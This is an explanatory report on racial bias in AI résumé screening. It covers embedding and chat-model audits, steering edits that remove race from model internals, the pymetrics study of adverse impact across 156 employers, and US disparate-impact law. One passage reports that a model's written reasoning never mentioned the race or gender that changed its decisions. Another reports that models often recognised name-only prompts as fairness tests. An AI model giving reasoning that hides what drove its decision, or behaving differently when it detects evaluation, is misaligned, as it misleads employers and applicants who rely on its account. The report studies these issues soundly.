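effect size = (average association of white names − average association of Black names) / standard deviation of the association across all the names

Similarity here means cosine similarity. If white names had an average association of 0.08 and Black names 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effect size would be 1.2. Caliskan and colleagues found that white names were closer to pleasant words than Black names were, including when they used names from the 2004 résumé experiment. The test measures associations that a program has learned from text, and these don't necessarily affect hiring decisions.

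### Embedding models that rank résumés

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested the use of embedding models to screen résumés. An embedding model turns a whole document into one vector. Software can then rank résumés by their similarity to a job description, without the model writing any text, and this ranking affects which applicants get seen.

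The researchers tested three embedding models, all built on the language model Mistral-7B. They added names to 554 résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They used 20 first names each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. For each job description, they selected the 10 percent of résumés most similar to it and checked whether the groups appeared equally often. With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each comparison.

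| Comparison | White names preferred | Black names preferred |
|---|---|---|
| All names, white names more common | 85.1% of tests | 8.6% |
| All names, equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% |
| Men only, white names more common | 100% | 0% |
| Women only, white names more common | 48.1% | 25.9% |

In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large text corpus, because the United States has about 5.5 times as many white people as Black people. When Wilson and Caliskan instead chose white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the models preferred the Black names more often than the white ones. Their 2025 summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, includes the 85.1 percent figure but not this result.

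Both versions are valid, but they measure different effects. The first lets a name's rarity vary with race roughly as it does among real applicants, and the second holds rarity fixed. If the models mark down rare names, Black applicants lose places in practice, even though a white applicant with an equally rare name would too. The second version's result is evidence against the idea that the models mark down Black names as such.

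The percentages give the share of tests in which a difference was statistically significant, not the size of the gap, so a preference in all 27 tests could mean many lost places or only a few.

### Chat models that rate or choose applicants

Several audits have put similar questions to chat models. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, used real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. Gao and colleagues copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters, using invented candidates for real job postings. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, varied how much information about the employer the prompt included. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested both dialect and names placed in short introductions.

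| Audit | Material and task | Models | Names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 applications with interview transcripts, rated 1 to 5 | 11 | 20 full names for each race and gender, from voter records | A few points in hiring rates, generally favouring Black names |
| Gao and colleagues | 24,024 pairs of candidates, yes or no to a phone screen | 14 | Lists from the two human experiments | From 2.1 points for white names to 3.0 for Black names |
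| Karvonen and Marks, simple prompts | Résumés and short scenarios, yes or no to an interview | 4 open models | Names typical of each group | Under 2 points |
| Karvonen and Marks, company details | Résumés, yes or no to an interview | The open models and 3 commercial ones | Names typical of each group | Up to about 11 points for Black names |
| Törnberg | 211 short introductions, yes or no to "hireable" | 19 | 40 first names for each group | 3.1 points for Black names |

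Only one model in the table, GPT-3.5, clearly favoured white names. This model, which Gao and colleagues date to May 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, similar to the one Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four had no clear gap. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. The largest gap, 3.01 points, was in a small version of Llama 3.1.

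Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. But their older generation consists of a single model, GPT-3.5, and Gaebler and colleagues found that it rated Black teaching applicants higher than white ones. The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and one asked it for a single word while the other asked for a written summary and several scores. A model's age alone therefore doesn't determine which group it rates higher.

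Averages by race can hide worse results for Black men. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to women. Black men also did worst in the embedding tests.

A model can respond to names even when its average gap is near zero. Each of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit changed its answer with the name in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3 percent, and the small Llama model did so in 15 percent. Most of these changes cancel out in the average, but each one determines whether an applicant gets a call. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the evaluative wording varied at the extremes. In a simulation, this variation made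 hiring decisions less stable without consistently harming any one group.

### More hireable but less self-disciplined

Törnberg's introductions contained almost nothing relevant to a job. After the name, one read, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about these introductions. The table shows some of the differences between their answers for people with Black names and for people with white names.

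| Question | Average gap in points | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | 19 of 19 | 0 |
| Sociable | +1.7 | 16 | 1 |
| Gossipy | +1.9 | 18 | 2 |
| Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 | 1 |
| Ambitious | −1.9 | 15 | 2 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 | 7 |

No single model's gap in hireability was significant, so the evidence is that all 19 gaps had the same direction. If each gap's direction were an independent coin toss, all 19 would match about once in 262,000 tries. But the models aren't independent, because they were trained on overlapping text and assessed the same names and introductions. Random variation within each model is unlikely to have produced the agreement, but the agreement is weaker evidence that another set of names would give the same result.

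The models answered the questions about hireability and self-discipline separately, so the answers don't contradict each other. Depending on how an employer sets up a tool, the same model might slightly favour Black names when asked whom to hire, but favour white names when the tool adds up its scores for self-discipline and ambition.

### Audits from late 2026

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They combined 40 names with 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency care. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

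Black applicants' ratings averaged 0.047 points higher than white applicants', and the rates of positive decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points. A larger follow-up test of hiring found that any disadvantage for Black applicants in the rankings was at most 0.052 positions, while being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.11 positions. The tests of lending and emergency care were less precise and could have missed a small disadvantage.

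Given four copies of a profile that differed only in the name, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show special caution about race. When asked about the purpose of the name-only task, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89 percent of cases.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also mixed stronger and weaker profiles, with each race appearing equally often at every level of quality. The models' responses now identified the task as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2 percent of the time, and the rankings still showed no racial gap. At least in hiring, this is evidence against the suspicion that models treat names equally only when they detect a test.

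Keita and colleagues did find racial differences in November 2026, but in older models and a different task. Five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for six racial or ethnic groups and two genders. With the models acting as ordinary recruiters, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. Estimates tended to be highest for Asian versions and lowest for white and Native American versions.

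The résumés signalled race through names, affiliations and, for some groups, languages, so the differences can't be attributed to names alone. When the researchers asked four of the models to identify the applicants' groups, the models recognised white versions as white in only 8 percent of answers. White applicants' lower salaries may therefore partly reflect the lack of a clear minority signal.

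### Ranking or training?

The embedding models ranked résumés, while most chat models judged them one at a time. Ranking alone probably does not explain the difference, because Vohra and Ravikiran's chat models also ranked applicants and showed no penalty for Black names. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models ranking equally qualified candidates selected them at different rates by group, but sometimes favoured historically marginalised groups.

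Training is a more plausible explanation. The people who judge chat models' answers during training can easily spot a lower rating for Lakisha than for Emily. An embedding model produces only a vector, so there is no rating for them to read. Gaebler and colleagues, like Törnberg, suspect that training meant to correct bias produced the advantage for non-white candidates. This would explain why the models favour Black names in ratings of hireability but not of self-discipline, and why they do not favour AAE. It also fits Hofmann and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, in which human feedback improved the associations with Black people but not those with AAE.

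This explanation does not easily account for all of Törnberg's own results. The models rated people with Arab names 7.6 points more hireable than people with white names, but rated people with Hispanic names 0.1 points lower on average, and only seven of 19 models favoured them. Training that taught models to favour minority applicants in general should have raised the ratings for Hispanic names too. None of these audits tested the explanation directly by comparing the same model before and after that training.

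A good test of the difference between embedding and chat models would compare versions of both built on the same base model, using the same résumés and names. The closest comparison so far comes from Gaebler and colleagues, who included a chat version of Mistral 7B, a close relative of Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models. They found smaller racial gaps in Mistral's models than in the other models they tested, but the two studies used different names, jobs and measures.

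### Names also signal class

A name carries information about education and income as well as race. If a model associates distinctively Black names with poorer families, it is responding partly to class when it sees them. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from class. Törnberg's list of Black names spans several generations, from Hattie and Luther to Jaylen, so age could matter as well.

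Class bias would normally lower the ratings of people with names that suggest poverty, so it can't easily explain why models favour Black names. It could, however, make that preference look smaller than it is. It could also contribute to the lower ratings for self-discipline.

Gaebler and colleagues checked whether individual names mattered beyond the group they signalled, and found only small effects. This suggests the class associations of particular names had little influence on the ratings. But they chose the names that most strongly signalled each group, and these may vary less in class than names in general. A stronger test would compare Black and white names whose bearers have similar family incomes and education.

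Other parts of a résumé may reveal more about class than the name does. Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, found that recent models were less biased by race and gender but still had significant bias related to educational background. Because Black and white Americans attend particular colleges at different rates, that bias could produce a racial gap in selection even if the model ignored names.

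### What happens when the prompt is more realistic

Karvonen and Marks found little bias when they used short prompts that told the models not to discriminate. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In one Mistral model, the gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants, although the prompts still included the instructions against discrimination. When the prompts described Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

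The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before answering, but it came back when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10 percent of candidates. Meta's description included phrases about welcoming "people from all backgrounds", which could have led the models to favour minority applicants, but removing these phrases made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so an employer who read it without also testing the same résumés under different names would miss the bias.

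Realistic detail doesn't always produce such large gaps. Gao and colleagues named the company, job title and location, but found no gap larger than about 3 points. Gaebler and colleagues changed the wording of their prompt and replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, which had only modest effects. Karvonen and Marks' averages, by contrast, come from prompts with instructions against discrimination, which may push models towards Black applicants when combined with other details.

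In the newest audit, Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap in five models. However, they used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under those conditions. The audit is good evidence about simple tests, but the five models might behave differently with a company's full instructions.

### Removing race inside the model

Deleting names from applications leaves many other clues to the applicants' race. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the teaching applications, then trained a simple model to predict race from what was left. The model did almost as well as it did with the full applications.

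Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's internal calculations. As with the steering method for AAE, they started by finding a direction in the model's internal state. Here it is the scaled difference between the average states for invented scenarios about white people and about Black people, written as u and given a length of 1. While the model reads a résumé, the edit changes its internal state v to

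v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the state's position along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the white average is 2 and the Black average is 6, then b is 4. The edit sets every applicant's position along this direction to 4 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

In four open models, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also lowered the models' scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks had first tried setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint, but that badly damaged some of the models.

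The edit also reduced bias when a college signalled the applicant's race. Without the edit, the models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Editing the race direction greatly reduced this preference. The colleges could differ in prestige as well as race, but the researchers had found the direction using separate scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so the reduction is good evidence that the models were responding at least partly to race.

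An edit learned in one setting doesn't always work in another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, located race information in models making university admissions decisions, then used it to try to correct hiring decisions. In a Gemma model, this cut their measure of bias by 63 percent, from 7.28 to 2.67. In Llama 3.2 it had no meaningful effect, and they concluded that models represent race differently for different tasks. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and a different method, and either difference could explain their better results.

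Editing also requires access to a model's internal state. Developers can edit their own models, and employers can edit open ones, but a company that sends résumés to a commercial model over the internet generally can't. It can still run each résumé under several names and compare the answers, provided it uses the same prompt as for real applicants.

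## Hiring software used by 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied how hiring software treats real applicants, which tests that swap names on invented résumés can't show. It used recommendations by pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, more than half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion. The contract for the study let pymetrics remove confidential information from the paper but not block its publication.

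The software scored only how applicants played games, so an applicant's name could not lower their score. For some positions, it was still far less likely to recommend Black applicants than others.

### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. Nobody wins or loses. The software converts each person's play into a list of numbers, and pymetrics builds a model for the job in three steps:

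1. At least 50 current employees in the role play the games. Their results are the positive examples.
2. pymetrics draws a comparison group at random from people who have played before.
3. The model learns which results distinguish the employees from the comparison group.

An applicant who plays like the employees gets a score near 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, on average 58 percent of the applicants for a position. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. They had no data on whom the employers interviewed or hired.

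In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe how pymetrics tried to prevent racial gaps. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. Race was not an input to the models. Before using a model, the company ran it on a "bias group" of more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group. If any group's impact ratio was below 0.8, pymetrics tried other combinations of game results, and it did not use any model that failed. Once a model was in use, the company repeated the check on real applicants.

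### How pooling hides a gap

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, who had the highest rate of any group. The pooled impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that this is the wrong calculation because the federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. An invented example with two jobs shows the problem.

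| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, but the gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out when the results are combined. A Black applicant for a finance job does not benefit from a warehouse model that favors Black applicants.

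Pooling can also hide gaps that favor the same group at every job. Suppose one job accepts 80 percent of white and 60 percent of Black applicants, and another accepts 40 and 30 percent. The ratio of the Black acceptance rate to the white rate is 0.75 at both jobs. If 80 percent of Black applicants and 35 percent of white applicants apply to the first job, and the rest apply to the second, the pooled acceptance rate is 54 percent for each group.

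### The results for separate positions

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ applicants and pass rates s₁ and s₂, the test is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the pass rate of both groups combined. A gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. In the finance job above, z is 2.8. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and then corrected for the number of positions tested.

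| Group | Pooled pass rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Among occupations with more than a dozen positions, the share of tested positions with adverse impact on Black applicants ranged from 3 percent in sales to 17 percent in computing and mathematics. More than half of the tested positions had no occupation code.

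The 25.9 percent is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to affected positions, and many of those applications succeeded. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for Stanford HAI, gives it as a share of applicants, but 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one affected position. If the affected positions had accepted Black applicants at the rate of the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed, or 7.4 percent of the total.

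Those 11,513 applications were about 29% of the 39,986 that Black applicants sent to the affected positions. Their pass rate there was therefore on average about 29 percentage points below that of the most successful group, which puts the ratio between the two rates well below the 0.8 line.

Large gaps in opposite directions, as in the warehouse and finance example, were rare at pymetrics, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. The pooled ratio looked acceptable mainly because about three quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions other than the 82 with large gaps against them, which diluted those gaps. The gaps in the 82 positions are still large enough to account for the whole pooled difference, since adding the 11,513 missing recommendations would raise Black applicants' pooled pass rate from 52.5 to about 60 percent, slightly above the white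 rate.

### Chance and missing answers

With hundreds of tests, some positions will appear to show adverse impact by chance. Correcting for this reduced the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. The correction is designed to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the remaining positions, or roughly four.

The correction doesn't account for how the comparison group was chosen. The researchers compared each group with whichever group had the highest pass rate in that position, and a small group can come first by luck, which exaggerates the gap. Luck should affect the results for Hispanic and Black applicants to a similar extent, because Hispanic applicants sent about 133,000 applications and Black applicants about 155,000. Only six positions had adverse impact on Hispanic applicants, so small samples can't explain most of the 82 positions with adverse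 impact on Black applicants.

A more serious limitation is that the records don't include race for about 60 percent of applicants. Much of this data is missing because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. If an employer doesn't allow the question, its positions drop out of the analysis, but the ratios for other positions stay the same. A ratio would be wrong if, within one position, Black applicants who played like the employees were less willing to state their race than other Black applicants. The survey follows the games, so applicants probably answer it before they know the result. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues report in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that an internal pymetrics study of about 40,000 people found almost no relationship between race and willingness to answer.

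Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing answers make them underestimate the total harm. They are probably right about the number of people affected, because the count leaves out everyone whose race is unknown. The percentages could be too high or too low, depending on what happened in the positions they couldn't test.

The data also come from many countries. Only 16 percent of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. The study has no separate figures for African Americans.

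### How a model that passed could fail in use

Every standard pymetrics model was supposed to have a ratio of at least 0.8 before anyone used it. The gaps that appeared anyway have several possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

Game behaviour can be a proxy for race. Wilson and colleagues' audit of pymetrics compared racial groups on each of 64 game results. It found significant differences in between 18 and 33 percent of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test. The sample had more than 10,000 people, so some of these differences may be tiny. Their cause is unknown. Black players had more missing results, which pymetrics filled in with the median for all players. But when the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the impact ratio of the model they tested hardly changed.

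Most of the games were the same for every position, so a proxy can't by itself explain why only some positions had large gaps. Each model weighted the results differently, based on current employees. If a bank's 50 chosen analysts are mostly white, the model may give higher scores for habits of play that are common among white people but unrelated to analysis. With 64 results and so few employees, it may also fit patterns that arose by chance.

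The auditors tried to exploit this by giving the software invented employee data that over-represented groups such as white men. The software either produced a model that passed the fairness test or produced no model. A skewed workforce therefore shouldn't have led to a model that failed the test on the bias group, but the model could still fail it on applicants. Nobody has compared the racial make-up of the employees whose data was used for the 82 affected positions with that of the employees used for the other positions.

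The most direct explanation is that the applicants differ from the bias group, which came from past players in 191 countries, about 40 percent of them in the United States. Suppose a model passes 50 percent of the bias group's white members and 45 percent of its Black members, a ratio of 0.90. A consulting firm then uses the model, and its white applicants come largely from the same universities as its current staff and play much as the staff do. If 70 percent of the white applicants pass, compared with 49 percent of the Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70, even though the model hasn't changed. Wilson and colleagues warned of this problem in 2020 but considered the later checks on real applicants a reasonable safeguard, though they did not audit those checks.

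A gap could have escaped the company's tests in two other ways. Clients could ask for a different fairness test, and the audit covered only the standard procedure. The company's instructions also excluded any group that made up less than 2 percent of the data for a position, so the tests might have skipped Black applicants for positions where few had applied.

The pymetrics records could help distinguish between these explanations, because the company used only 555 models for its 1,746 positions. If the same model had a ratio of 0.9 at one employer and 0.6 at another, the likely cause would be differences between the applicants. If its ratio was low at every employer, the model would be the more likely cause. Bommasani and colleagues did not report this comparison, and their access to the data ended in December 2025.

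### Whether the scores were valid

The impact ratio doesn't show whether the games predict job performance. In the finance job example, the software recommended 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If 80 percent of the people it recommended would do the job well, compared with only 20 percent of those it rejected, the games would be measuring something useful, though a fairer test might do so equally well. If half of the people it recommended and half of those it rejected would do the job well, the games would reject more Black applicants than white applicants for no benefit.

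To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how well people performed after being hired, ideally including some whom the software had rejected. Bommasani and colleagues had no such data. The company's own tests mainly measured whether a model could distinguish current employees from other players. One audited model did this with an AUC of 0.72, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is evidence that the employees played differently, but not that applicants who play like them will be good at the job. The auditors left this question out of their review and encouraged pymetrics to publish its confidential validation results.

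### Rejection by many employers

The company reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who applied to several of its clients within that period was assessed on the same results. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. If each rejection were independent and happened at the average rate of 42 percent, about 3 percent would have been rejected from all four. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, about 21, or 4 percent, were not recommended for any.

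The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, so each was acceptable to at least one employer. These results combine applicants of all races, so they don't show whether Black applicants were more likely to be rejected everywhere they applied.

### The company's earlier findings

Wilson and colleagues did their audit in summer 2020, and pymetrics paid for it through a grant to their university. They concluded that the company's code carried out its fairness test as described and that the resulting models met the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers later studied real applicants and also found no differences large enough to prompt legal scrutiny, but they combined the results of different jobs. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it corrected every algorithm for bias and frequently checked the results for real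 applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues reproduced the reassuring pooled result, so the dispute is about which calculation matters. Bana told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the company's published audits had led her to expect an example of best practice. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

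### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The federal employment law Title VII also covers hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which lawyers call disparate impact. Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that a case traditionally has three steps. First, the applicant shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

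The evidence from pymetrics is relevant only to the first step. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The second step depends on evidence about job performance, which is missing. The third depends on whether a fairer model was available, which Bommasani and colleagues couldn't tell.

The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 would make all three steps harder for applicants. It limits liability to practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job. It requires proof that the practice itself caused the disparity, and an alternative that would serve the employer equally well. Under this reading, an applicant with statistics like those for the 82 positions would probably lose unless the games were an irrational or arbitrary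 test for the job.

The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, and Title VII has not changed. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions apply to AI screening as they do to any other hiring test. The EEOC's plan to withdraw the hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that the Supreme Court is due to hear a disparate-impact case that could affect employment law.

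Private lawsuits are therefore likely to matter more than federal enforcement. Two pending cases concern who is responsible for hiring software. In Harper, an applicant sued the employer directly. In Mobley, the parties dispute whether a software vendor can be liable as an employment agency, according to Mondaq. If only employers are liable, a company that relied on its vendor's pooled audit could still have to defend the results for its own jobs.

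New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to pool data from different positions and employers. An audit of pymetrics that pooled data this way could report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and miss the disparities in all 82 positions.
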